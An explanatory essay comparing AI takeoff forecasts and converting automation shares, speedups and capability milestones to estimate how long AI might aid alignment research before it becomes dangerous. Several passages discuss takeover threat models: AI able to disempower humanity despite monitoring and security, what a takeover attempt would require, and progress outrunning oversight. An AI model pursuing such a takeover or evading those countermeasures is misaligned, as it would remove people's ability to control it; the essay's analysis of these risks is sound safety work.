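# Where AI becomes useful for alignment research, and where it becomes dangerous, on the paths drawn by AI takeoff models

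## What takeoff models measure, and the two thresholds they leave out

AI takeoff models are quantitative forecasts of how quickly AI will move from automating a modest part of human work to automating nearly all of it. Forecasters build them from economic growth theory, data on computing power and a good deal of guesswork. They focus mostly on AI research, because AI that speeds it up leads to better AI sooner. A typical result is a curve showing the year when AI could do 20% of some body of work, the year when it could do all of it, and the time between.

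These curves don't show when AI becomes a real help with alignment research, or when people could no longer control it. Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether a given system does. It includes experiments on trained models, such as tests for deception, and theoretical work on how people could supervise a system more capable than they are.

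The plan to use AI labor to make later systems safe depends on AI becoming useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous, with enough time in between to do the work. A takeoff model that puts full automation in 2032 doesn't give either date. Readers have to infer what the share of tasks automated implies about safety, and much of the disagreement is about that inference.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

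Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, set out a structure that several later models share. He wrote it for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He asked how long it would take to get from *20%-AI* to *100%-AI*, meaning AI that could readily automate 20% or 100% of the cognitive tasks in the general economy, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020.

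AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable for an organisation even after paying for the engineering and workflow changes, and if the organisation could finish those changes within a year by making them a priority. Automating a task takes more than a single copy of an AI that can perform it, because there must be enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who now does the task. Cognitive tasks include the mental parts of manual jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak, but not the physical parts. The automation share therefore measures what AI could do after at most a year of adjustment. Firms may be slow to adopt AI, so 20%-AI could exist in an economy that still looks much as it did before.

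The model assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AI to do every cognitive task using 2020 algorithms, given a few years to experiment. Davidson's central guess was 10^36 arithmetic operations, while the largest training run he cited had used about 3 × 10^24. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. Davidson counts this as a gain in *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If 2025 algorithms need a tenth as many operations as 2020 algorithms to get the same result, each operation in 2025 counts as ten.

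Effective compute in the largest training run is therefore the product of the money spent on the run, the number of operations a dollar buys, and the quality of the software. Its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates, which Davidson estimated separately.

- **Spending** grows in two ways. World spending on computing for AI doubles about every three years, and developers can also concentrate a larger fraction of the world's chips on one run. He guessed that this fraction would triple each year until it hit a cap.
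- **Hardware** improves with research. In the historical data, each doubling of cumulative research spending went with about five doublings of operations per dollar.
- **Software** improves with research too, but at a lower rate of return, about 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of cumulative spending.

Investment speeds up when companies and governments grasp what AI is worth, which Davidson calls "wake up". He put this at the point when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks.

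Effective compute then determines the automation share, which is the fraction of cognitive tasks AI can perform. In the central case, this share is 20% after a training run of 10^32 effective operations and 100% after a run of 10^36, and the model interpolates in between. Each newly automated task adds AI labor to the economy, chip design and software research, which raises all three factors and therefore the size of the next run.

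To estimate how much this AI labor adds, suppose AI automates a share x of research tasks. The human researchers move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1 − x) times as many people, and total output rises by at least that factor, which is 2 when x = 50%. AI can also do far more work on its half of the tasks than people did, which raises output further until the human half limits progress. Under Davidson's guess about how tightly the tasks depend on each other, output rises by at most the cube of the first factor, or 8. He also adds a constraint for software research, because experiments need chips and extra labor cannot fully replace them.

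Davidson ran the calculation with and without this feedback. With human investment alone, a simple version takes about eight years to go from 20% to 100% of tasks, and a more careful version takes about twelve. Including AI's contribution to research shortens the twelve years to five. When he varied all the parameters over 10,000 simulations, the median was about three years, with a tenth of the results under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. Part of the drop from five years to three comes from simulations in which AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In those simulations, AI might already be doing 40% of the research when it can do 20% of all tasks.

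The distance itself is the least certain part. Davidson's best guess was that 100%-AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20%-AI, and he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. His evidence pulls in different directions:

- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. He guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the distance, which gives a factor of about 100,000.
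- In people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. Stretched a long way, that suggests a tenfold larger brain would cover the distance, and a tenfold larger model might take 100 times the training compute.
- Companies find it hard to automate part of a job. If partial automation is so awkward that AI must be nearly good enough for the whole job before anyone bothers, 20%-AI comes late and the gap shrinks.
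- Some tasks may need training on problems that take weeks or months to play out. In that case the last tasks cost far more than the first, and the gap exceeds 100,000.

A weakness of the brain comparison, as Davidson points out, is that it treats ability as one scale, while AI is far better at some tasks than at others, relative to people. This unevenness is the main reason to expect a wide gap. It also matters for alignment, because an AI could be strong at alignment research tasks and weak at the tasks that would make the AI dangerous, or the reverse.

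Davidson calls the choice of 20% as the starting mark "fairly arbitrary". A mark of 5% could reflect one or two isolated successes, such as automated driving, while by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. At 20%, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output, assuming that output is about $100 trillion and labor earns half of it. None of these reasons concerns safety, so a reader who treats 20%-AI as the point where AI starts to help with alignment is adding their own assumption.

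The report's dates are now outdated. Davidson's simulations in 2023 gave a median of 2043 for 100%-AI. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and the same model fitted to newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The change is clearest in software, where Davidson had cautiously assumed that the efficiency of training algorithms doubles every two and a half years. Two years later, he and a co-author put the doubling time at about six months. In his earlier sensitivity test, lowering the median training requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 operations moved the median date to 2033 and shortened the median takeoff to 1.7 years. Earlier arrival and faster takeoff tend to go together in this model, so moving the dates earlier generally means shortening the intervals too.

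### Models of a software explosion

Davidson's 2023 model covers the whole economy, and its main analysis ends near full automation. Two later papers start from the point where AI has completely taken over AI research. They study a possible *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress accelerates without more hardware because AI is improving AI software.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, describes two opposing effects. Better AI is better at AI research, which produces better AI, but each improvement takes more work than the last because the easy ones are found first. To judge which effect is stronger, Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software has been improving with how fast the research workforce has had to grow to sustain that improvement. They found that software probably improved faster than the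 workforce grew. In their model, that is enough for progress to accelerate once AI does the research.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, quantifies this. In its model, AIs do the research, so research labor grows in proportion to the level of software, S, while the computing power for experiments stays fixed. Three parameters determine how labor improves software. The parameter α is the weight of labor relative to experiments, λ accounts for crowding, since doubling the number of researchers working in parallel does not double their progress, and β measures how fast improvements get harder to find. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(λα − β), so each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before.

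Progress therefore accelerates if λα is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. If they are equal, every doubling takes the same time. Davidson and Houlden put the ratio λα/β between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Acceleration is therefore somewhat more likely than not, but the range is too wide and the median too close to 1 to establish whether progress will accelerate.

The size of the explosion also depends on the initial speed-up from full automation and on how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their median estimate is that this 900-fold increase in labor speeds up software progress only eightfold, because experiments still need chips and parallel workers get in each other's way. They assume that software can become between a million and 10^16 times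 more efficient before it reaches its limits, and that the returns to research shrink steadily on the way there. On these assumptions, they give about 60% odds to more than three years of AI progress within a single year.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released a model in December 2025 that covers both the approach to full automation and what follows it. The model is limited to software research and divides the skills behind that research into coding and *research taste*, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results.

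Stage one ends with the *Automated Coder*, AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the first version, the forecasters dated this milestone with measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates how long the software tasks that AI can complete would take a human. The forecasters extended the trend and guessed what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter for how the trend bends could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

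In August 2026 the forecasters revised the model and gave most weight to a different measure, *coding uplift*, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company. In the simplest version of the new method, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put uplift at about 2, meaning that AI adds one engineer's worth of work for every engineer. He estimated that this added work doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20, or 19 engineers' worth of added work. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. This puts the Automated Coder in the first half of 2028, close to the mid-2028 median he had already reached by a different method in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

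Stage two begins with the Automated Coder and ends when AI's research taste matches the best human researcher's, at which point AI can do all of the research. Taste gets its own stage because faster coding eventually stops helping much. A company with unlimited programmers still has a limited number of chips for experiments, so it gains more by picking better experiments than by writing them faster. The model calculates research effort by multiplying taste by the rate at which the company can run experiments. Research effort improves software, and better software raises effective compute, which improves both coding and taste.

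Stage three follows this loop once human researchers are no longer part of it. The question is whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, which resembles the earlier comparison of λα and β, with taste in place of labor. The milestones in this stage are *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence. The August revision also added the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

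### No variable for danger or for alignment

The omission is easy to check in the simplest of these models, which Thomas Kwa of METR built with eight parameters as a simpler alternative to the 33-parameter AI Futures Model. Its variables are human labor, computing power, software efficiency and the fraction of AI research tasks that AI has automated. One equation calculates software improvement from labor and compute, and another calculates automation from software and compute. Kwa assumed that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, and in most of his simulated paths that fraction passes 99% in the early to middle 2030s. Every quantity in the model concerns how much research gets done, so the model doesn't cover what the resulting AI would do with its abilities or whether anyone has learned to steer it.

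The larger models add detail of the same kind. In GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, investment buys computing power, computing power brings automation, and automation raises output, which pays for more investment. Its results are conditional forecasts about the economy. Davidson's framework can estimate when AI could readily automate 30% of research, or add $10 trillion a year to output. He says it cannot predict whether AI understands its own situation, whether it deceives or persuades better than people do, or whether it would kill everyone if it were not aligned. He thinks these are plausibly correlated with what the model tracks. He also guesses, without using the model, that AI capable of killing everyone would probably come before 100%-AI.

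The AI Futures Project's model comes closest to measuring danger with its milestone for AI that outperforms top experts at everything, since such an AI would presumably outperform them at hacking, strategy and persuasion. But the project's forecasters warn that the model's step from skill at AI research to general skill is very rough, so any estimate of when AI becomes dangerous based on this milestone relies on the part of the model they trust least. How dangerous an AI is also depends partly on who is watching it and what it has access to, and none of the curves includes these factors.

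These models have no term for how much AI labor goes to alignment research rather than to making AI more capable, or for how far that labor would get. Forethought's scenario also removes one way alignment work could affect the pace, because Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to help people understand new developments or to make sure the AI is safe. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have likewise been conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. These assumptions are reasonable for finding out how fast AI could progress, but they mean that a short interval between two milestones is partly a result of assuming that no one slows down.

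In the August revision, one of the project's three forecasters suggested that poor alignment could become the bottleneck for the Automated Coder, because AI that is careless with the truth or with instructions is less useful as a programmer. He treated this as a reason to doubt the model's dates and did not add a variable for it. If he is right, the models' milestones already depend partly on progress in alignment, at least in the everyday sense of AI that does its job honestly.

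### Grades of usefulness and danger

Takeoff models have no variable for either threshold, so people set the thresholds themselves, in different ways. The *usefulness threshold* is the point at which AI helps alignment research to a stated degree. Three degrees come up repeatedly in the debate.

At the lowest grade, AI is an assistant that writes code, runs experiments or searches the literature, while a person chooses the question and checks the answer. An untrustworthy assistant wastes time and may slip in errors, but the person still decides what to believe. Coding uplift is a fair proxy for this grade because much of alignment research is programming.

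The next grade is bulk labor, where AI does most of the work and people direct it. The closest quantity in the models is a high automation share for AI research. The match is imperfect because people can no longer read everything, so the work's value depends on how well they can judge it from samples, tests and the reports of other AIs. They can recognize a better training algorithm by its benchmark score, but they may not discover that an argument for a system's safety is flawed until the system acts.

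At the highest grade, people let AI decide which alignment research to pursue and judge whether its successors are safe. They accept its judgment because they cannot check it in time or at all. The AI must therefore be trustworthy as well as capable, and a capability forecast contains no information about trustworthiness. An AI could match the best human researchers, as forecast, and still be unfit for this role.

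The *danger threshold* is the point at which AI could disempower humanity despite security, monitoring and other countermeasures that limit what it could do if it tried to act against people. The threshold concerns ability, so an AI past it might have no wish to harm anyone. People's safety would then depend on what the AI wants, because they could no longer stop it. Better countermeasures raise the threshold, so it has no fixed place on a curve of effective compute.

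Many writers use "dangerous" for a weaker condition, in which AI progress is too fast for people to oversee. Forethought argues that in a software explosion, safeguards that were adequate for one month's systems could quickly become inadequate for later ones. This could happen even if the AI is well behaved and unable to overpower anyone, because people would not have time to test one system before the next arrives. The relevant measure is the overall progress speedup, which is how many times faster AI improves in total after accounting for limits such as computing power for experiments. Takeoff models do forecast this speedup, but they don't specify how fast is too fast for a given company or regulator.

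The time between usefulness and danger also depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose that AI becomes good enough for bulk alignment labor at a tenth of the effective compute at which it could disempower humanity. In Davidson's simple case without automation, effective compute grows about threefold a year, so the two points would be about two years apart. At the tenfold yearly growth that Forethought reports for recent AI development, they would be one year apart. If automated research then makes progress ten times faster, the gap shrinks to about five weeks. Two people who agree on the order of the thresholds and the distance between them in capability can therefore still disagree about whether the AI would have time to do anything useful.

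More often, the two sides are using different thresholds, so both can be right about the same takeoff curve. Someone who expects AI to help with alignment long before it is dangerous usually means help from an assistant or a large supervised workforce, and by dangerous means able to take over the world. Someone who expects the help to come too late tends to mean AI that can be put in charge or can solve the hardest problems alone, and may consider runaway progress dangerous in itself.

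## How automation shares, speedups and capability milestones convert into one another

Writers state the usefulness and danger thresholds in different units: the share of research that AI has automated, a speedup, or a named milestone such as the Automated Coder. Comparing their claims requires a rough conversion between these units.

### From a share of tasks to a speedup of labor

The simplest conversion, which is an illustration and not a forecast, assumes that AI does part of the work instantly and for free. If a research project takes 100 hours of human work and AI takes over 20 of them, the same people have 80 hours left and finish 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. In general, automating a share f of research labor speeds it up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is also Davidson's starting point. Automating two-thirds of the work gives a speedup of 3, automating 90% gives 10, and automating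 99% gives 100. The curve is steep near the end, where going from 90% to 95% doubles the speed of labor, as much as going from nothing to 50% does.

The formula assumes that AI's part of the work costs nothing, takes no time and needs no checking. It also assumes that people are equally good at whatever remains, so that a programmer whose coding is automated can choose experiments as well as the people who already do it. Both assumptions make the formula overestimate the speedup. It also assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, which makes the estimate too low because a company then gains nothing when AI does far more of the automated tasks than people ever did.

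Automating a fraction f of the work caps labor's speedup at 1/(1 − f) only if tasks must be done in fixed proportions. Davidson drops that assumption, so the gain in his model can reach the cube of 1/(1 − f). The AI Futures Project assumes a weaker effect for coding. According to Kwa's research note for METR, the project's model allows only a small degree of substitution between tasks, which in Davidson's formula caps the gain at 1/(1 − f) to the power of 1.5. With 90% of the work automated, labor's speedup is therefore capped at 10 with fixed proportions, about 32 on the AI Futures Project's assumption and 1,000 on Davidson's.

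The word "speedup" is also ambiguous. Ten times the labor could mean ten times as many researchers, or the same researchers working ten times as fast. Faster researchers are worth more, because they can learn from one experiment before designing the next. For coding, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that the gain in speed is about the square root of the gain in numbers. A hundred times as many programmers are then worth about as much as programmers who work ten times as fast. Automating 90% of research frees people to work on the rest, so each remaining task gets about ten times as many people, but they don't think any faster. If the rule holds for research as a whole, this is worth about as much as tripling everyone's speed.

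### From labor to overall progress

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research measures AI capability by labor acceleration in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024). An AI gives a labor acceleration of 3 if it is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work three times as fast. The baseline is employees who have only the AI systems that were public in January 2023. The company has about six months to integrate the new AI and may spend as much on running it as on salaries.

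Greenblatt preferred this to a measure of total progress because people disagree about how much a shortage of chips holds research back, and he wanted to discuss the AI's ability separately from that. To get from one to the other he used this formula, where a is labor acceleration and t is the fraction of the gain that a company loses to limited compute:

overall speedup = 2/5 × ((a − 1)(1 − t) + 1) + 3/5

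The 2/5 is his estimate of the share of AI progress that comes from better software. The other 3/5 comes mostly from larger training runs and continues at its old pace. With a = 3 and t = 25%, the added speed of 2 shrinks to 1.5, software improves 2.5 times as fast, and the total is 2/5 × 2.5 + 3/5 = 1.6. For a = 10 he gave about 3.2, which implies a t of about 39%. He expected this loss to grow with each doubling of labor, as income tax rates do in higher brackets. Without the loss, the totals would be 1.8 and 4.6.

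These results depend heavily on guesses that Greenblatt himself has varied. He suggested taking the square root of labor acceleration as another reasonable way to allow for limited compute, which lowers the two results to about 1.3 and 1.9. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he put the software share of progress at perhaps 60% to 80% instead of 40%. With that share and the original allowance for limited compute, a labor acceleration of 3 gives an overall speedup of 1.9 to 2.2, and 10 gives 4.3 to 5.4. Under Greenblatt's own estimates, a tenfold acceleration of labor could therefore mean AI progress at anywhere from about two to five times its usual pace.

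Greenblatt also described the AI he expected at each level.

- **3x AI** seems about as smart as a weak junior engineer, from the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires, but is very fast, persistent and knowledgeable. It sometimes does really stupid things. It works partly in close collaboration with people and partly alone on longer tasks, and can handle tasks that take a person about four hours.
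- **10x AI** seems as smart as the median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic, keeps the advantages in speed and knowledge, and is still somewhat less robust than a person. Its tasks take a person about two days.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI**, as Greenblatt defines it, must also be at least twice as fast as the experts and cost no more than five times as much. Greenblatt guessed that labor acceleration might exceed 30 here, and mentioned rough calculations that put overall progress at about 15 times its normal pace. People's help no longer matters.

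He put question marks after the first two task lengths, and the four-hour one looks wrong. In April 2026 he guessed that the best AI at Anthropic matched a company engineer on tasks of around five hours, but that the engineering speedup was only 1.6 and the overall speedup 1.15 to 1.2. The comparison isn't exact, because the five hours refers only to engineering tasks, but AI seems to have passed four hours while giving far less than the threefold acceleration he associated with that length.

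A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected to the definition because companies now train models with the help of other AIs, which generate data and grade answers. Without that help the training method might not work at all, however fast the staff worked, so a fairly weak model might already count as more than a twofold acceleration. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would do or typically do, and conceded that this made the definition "less precise". Under this narrower definition, an AI that is mediocre at employees' usual tasks but superb at mass-producing training exercises for its successors could cause very fast progress and still count as less than a twofold acceleration.

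### METR's simpler model

Kwa's model combines the two conversions. He assumes fixed proportions, so human labor L counts as L/(1 − f) once AI has automated a share f of AI research. Research output is (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ, where C is compute, and α and ζ set how much labor and compute each contribute.

Kwa's ranges put α, the exponent on labor, between about 0.1 and 0.35, so adding labor has a weak effect. If compute stays fixed, automating 90% of research speeds up software progress by a factor of only 1.2 to 2.2, and automating 99% by 1.6 to 5. Greenblatt's formula gives a factor of 6.5 for tenfold labor. The estimates differ partly because Greenblatt's tenfold acceleration means staff who work ten times as fast, rather than ten times as many staff. But even if that acceleration is worth a hundred times as many people, Kwa's exponents give a speedup of at most 5 times.

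Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. He chose 99% because AI in his model approaches full automation but never reaches it, and people remain the bottleneck on the rest. Research output still grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most of his simulations, and compute growth contributes more to this than labor growth. Reading "99% automated" as "a hundred times faster" would therefore misstate both the size of the effect and its cause.

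### The AI Futures ladder

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what an AI could do if someone dropped it into the present day. In order, they are:

1. **Automated Coder.** Using 5% of the leading company's compute, the AI alone gets as much coding done as the company's human programmers would without any AI.
2. **Superhuman AI Researcher.** The AI is also as good at research taste as a staff of human researchers who all match the company's best. It can do all of AI research.
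3. **Superintelligent AI Researcher.** The AI exceeds the best researcher by twice the margin by which the best exceeds the median. The forecasters count these margins in standard deviations, so if the best researcher is three above the median, the AI has to be nine above it.
4. **Top-expert-dominating AI.** With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.
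5. **Artificial superintelligence.** The AI exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Greenblatt also uses the fourth milestone, but in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) he worries that the remote-jobs test is weaker than intended. He would also require the AI to beat the best human experts in any reasonably important field of research that people can do remotely.

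The first milestone is the easiest to tie to a speedup. Kokotajlo expects a coding uplift of about 20x at that point, and the full model's median is 32x. The AI Futures Project thinks the true figure is a little below the model's, because the model doesn't account for AI being able to complete some coding tasks less efficiently than people. Under the 1/(1 − f) formula, an uplift of 20x to 32x corresponds to automating 95% to 97% of coding.

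An Automated Coder depends on people more than its name suggests. The definition requires only that a company's AI alone get as much coding done as its programmers alone, and together they get 20 to 32 times as much done as either. If the company then fired its programmers or gave up the AI, it would lose at least 95% of its coding output. AI may acquire research taste fairly soon afterwards. Under Kokotajlo's settings in the first version of the model, AI has the taste of a median researcher at an AI company by the time the coding speedup is equivalent to programmers working about ten times as fast, rather than to having ten times as many of them.

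The forecasters turned to coding uplift partly because it was unclear which task length corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length did. They also added a third method, based on the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods give similar dates, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people guessed which uplift, revenue and task length correspond to the milestone. They acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased these guesses.

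### Cotra's test of removing the people

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast Davidson's model builds on, defines automation by what would happen if the people left. In her farming example from *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a modern farm would probably lose well over 90% of its yield without its machines. It would lose all of it without people, because the machines can't run the farm on their own. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

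Applied to AI research, her first milestone is *adequacy*, when AI could make at least some progress without people. At *parity*, a company would lose more by giving up its AI than by dismissing all its human researchers. At *supremacy*, research would go faster without people, just as a chess computer now plays better without a human partner. Cotra thought that adequacy was very close and might conceivably have arrived already. It would be hard to notice, because no company hands its research to AI that can barely do it. She guessed that parity would take another couple of years, and supremacy up to a year after that. She also applies the three milestones to AI production, meaning chips, power plants and everything else that AI needs to run.

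Cotra's test for full automation is whether the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and see progress on relevant benchmarks slow by less than 25%, a number she calls arbitrary. Greenblatt uses a stricter version, in which progress slows by only about 5%, but the choice of threshold seems to matter little. In early 2026 he gave parity a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and full automation 26%. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) in August that parity and full automation by her 25% test probably arrive at similar times.

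Cotra's milestones don't convert neatly into automation shares. Under fixed proportions, a company that has automated 99% of its research and then loses its people produces nothing, because nobody does the last 1%. A company can therefore have a hundredfold speedup of labor without having reached adequacy. In practice AI may be able to do the remaining tasks badly, so the company could have reached adequacy long before it automated 99% of its research. An automation share counts the tasks that AI does well enough to take over and doesn't measure how well AI would do the rest.

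### The milestones side by side

The table combines the scales. The order is firm within each author's scale but only a rough guess across scales. For the first three rows and the Automated Coder, the shares come from the 1/(1 − f) formula, and the first overall speedup comes from Greenblatt's formula with a 25% loss to compute.

| Milestone | Source | Share automated | Labor speedup | Overall progress speedup |
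|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of research labor | Illustration | 20% | 1.25 | about 1.1 |
| 3x AI | Greenblatt | 67% | 3 | 1.6 |
| 10x AI | Greenblatt | 90% | 10 | about 3.2 |
| Adequacy in AI research | Cotra | no fixed share | not given | not given |
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | 95–97% of coding | 20–32, coding only | not given |
| Parity in AI research | Cotra | no fixed share | not given | not given |
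| Removing all technical staff slows progress by under 25% | Cotra | near full | not given | not given |
| 99% automation of AI research | METR | 99% | 100 | software alone: 1.6–5 at fixed compute |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | 100% of AI research | not given | not given |
| Supremacy in AI research | Cotra | 100% of AI research | not given | not given |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | 100% of AI research | not given | not given |
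| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI Futures Project; speedups from Greenblatt | virtually all cognitive tasks | perhaps over 30 | roughly 15 |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI Futures Project | virtually all cognitive tasks | not given | not given |

Greenblatt's figure of over 30 for AI that beats every expert is lower than METR's 100 for AI that still needs people. Greenblatt's figure measures how much faster the staff would have to work, while METR's measures how many more people each remaining task gets. Kokotajlo's square-root rule converts METR's 100 to 10 on Greenblatt's scale, so the more capable AI then has the higher figure, as expected.

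### Why the conversions are loose

An automation share depends on how its author weights the tasks. Suppose a team spends 60 hours on routine coding and 40 on choosing and interpreting experiments, and the second kind of work pays three times as much per hour. If AI takes over the coding, it automates 60% of the hours but only a third of the payroll. The formula gives a speedup of 2.5 by hours and 1.5 by pay, and the lower figure is more realistic if the coders can't do the better-paid work.

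Authors also count different sets of tasks, which changes the length of takeoff. Davidson's takeoff is longer when measured by AI research tasks than by tasks in the whole economy, because by the time the economy-wide measure starts, AI has already automated more than a fifth of the research.

Once people have AI, they also do more of the tasks where it helps most, including some that weren't worth doing before. This raises the automated share of their current work even if the AI has not improved. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand, but without AI might never have built one. According to Redwood Research, staff at the leading companies might truthfully say that their current work would take 3 to 20 times as long without AI. Greenblatt prefers to ask how much faster they would have to work to be as well off without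 it, which is how he got his figure of 1.6. For the same reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the value they created, instead of how much time it saved them. Greenblatt raised the issue again in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asking what Anthropic meant when it reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos model.

Subtracting one milestone's median date from another's overstates the time between them. Greenblatt's median for parity in AI research is early 2031, and his median for top-expert-dominating AI is about three and a half years later. Yet if parity arrives before 2035, he expects the step between them to take only about 1.75 years, so subtracting the medians roughly doubles the time that seems available for alignment research. The medians are further apart because each forecast includes some chance of a very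 long delay, and these chances add up and push the later median further out.

The least visible assumption is how task difficulty is spread out. Besides the 20% and 100% marks, Davidson's model needs marks at 5%, 10% and 50%, which its code sets from the size of the gap between 20% and 100%. A wider gap moves the 50% mark up and the marks below 20% down.

Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson guessed, 10^39 operations instead of 10^36, but still assumes that automating 20% of tasks takes 10^32. In the model, AI then automates 5% of tasks with about a twelfth of the compute it needed before, even though nothing about the easy tasks has changed. Because investors "wake up" at 6%, the surge in spending comes about two and a half years earlier. The compute needed to automate 50% of tasks rises by a factor of nearly 20. Assuming the opposite,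 that some algorithmic trick would carry AI from 20% straight to everything, delays the surge by three years.

A different spread removes this side effect by tying the early marks to the 20% mark alone. It also moves the 50% mark higher when the hardest tasks get harder. In the example with 10^39 operations, it lengthens takeoff from about 8.6 years to 11. There is little evidence for either spread. Davidson guessed that the distance from 1% to 20% is at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, but in his model's central case everything below 20% fits within a factor of 100, while the rest spans a factor of 10,000.

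The newer models make the same uncertainty an explicit parameter. In the AI Futures Project's model, it determines whether AI automates coding tasks nearly all at once or leaves a long tail of hard ones. In Kwa's model, it is how much effective compute must grow to raise automation from 50% to 73%, with a range of 4.5-fold to 67-fold. On the same curve, going from 50% to 99% requires growth of between about a thousandfold and 240 million-fold. At the growth rate he assumes for early 2026, about 13-fold a year, it would take 2.7 to 7.5 years to go from 50% automation, which doubles research labor, to 99%, which multiplies it by a hundred.

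## The view that AI helps alignment research well before it can overpower people

On the most hopeful reading of the takeoff models, AI that is already useful for alignment research still has to improve a lot before it can overpower people. Until then, it would do a large part of that research under supervision, and any takeover attempt would fail.

In a 2023 post on lessons from his takeoff research, Davidson expected that AI would be able to perform over 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably over 85%, before it could disempower humanity. These percentages are shares of the whole economy's cognitive work, and they are his judgment, not results of his model.

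Davidson offered them in support of another estimate, a 15% chance that AI becomes able to disempower humanity while still adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy. Automating about 6% of cognitive tasks would add that much. The two estimates are compatible because one is about what AI could do and the other is about what people use it for. He expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years. If the AI was aligned, he expected firms to take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to over 95%.

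He gave these reasons for not putting the chance higher than 15%:

- An AI that can do 6% of tasks is far less capable than one that can do 60% or 85%, so companies would normally have time to earn the $3 trillion along the way.
- People are actively trying to make AI economically valuable, and actively trying to prevent it from being able to disempower humanity.
- He thought that AI able to do everything would be hard to build and was unlikely before 2030, when AI might already be adding more than $3 trillion a year.

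The argument from difficulty has since weakened, because his model, when fitted to newer data, puts 100%-AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. That leaves less time for economic effects to build up before then. Even in 2023, he considered the 15% estimate less robust than his others.

The argument from effort is stronger, and it applies to alignment research as much as to profit. People give an AI that does research its tasks, data and computing power, and correct its mistakes. An AI attempting a takeover would have to get what it needs against resistance, and a single mistake could expose it. It would probably also need a wider range of skills than research requires. So an AI could be a very productive researcher and still have no realistic way to seize power.

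### How long the interval would last

Davidson's best guess was that 100%-AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20%-AI. If the requirement rises by the same factor at each step, every further 20 percentage points of automation take ten times as much. He thought that effective compute in the largest training runs would probably grow more than fivefold a year over this period, and could grow a hundredfold a year.

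| Share of cognitive tasks | Effective compute relative to 20%-AI | Time after 20%-AI at 5x a year | Time after 20%-AI at 100x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 times | 2.9 years | 1.0 year |
| 85% | about 1,800 times | 4.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 100% | 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 2.0 years |

If AI starts to help at 20% and becomes dangerous at 60%, alignment researchers have 1 to 3 years of its help. If it becomes dangerous at 85% instead, they have 1.5 to 4.5 years.

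The even spacing is an assumption with no particular evidence behind it. If going from 20% to 60% took only ten times as much effective compute, with the rest of the distance lying beyond 60%, AI would get from 20% to 60% in half the time. The total distance is even less certain. At the low end of Davidson's range, a factor of ten, AI gets from 20% to 60% in under nine months at the slower growth rate and three months at the faster one. At the high end, a factor of a hundred million, it takes nearly six years at the slower rate and two years at the faster one. Growth would also speed up as AI took over more of the research, so AI would cover the last part faster than the first.

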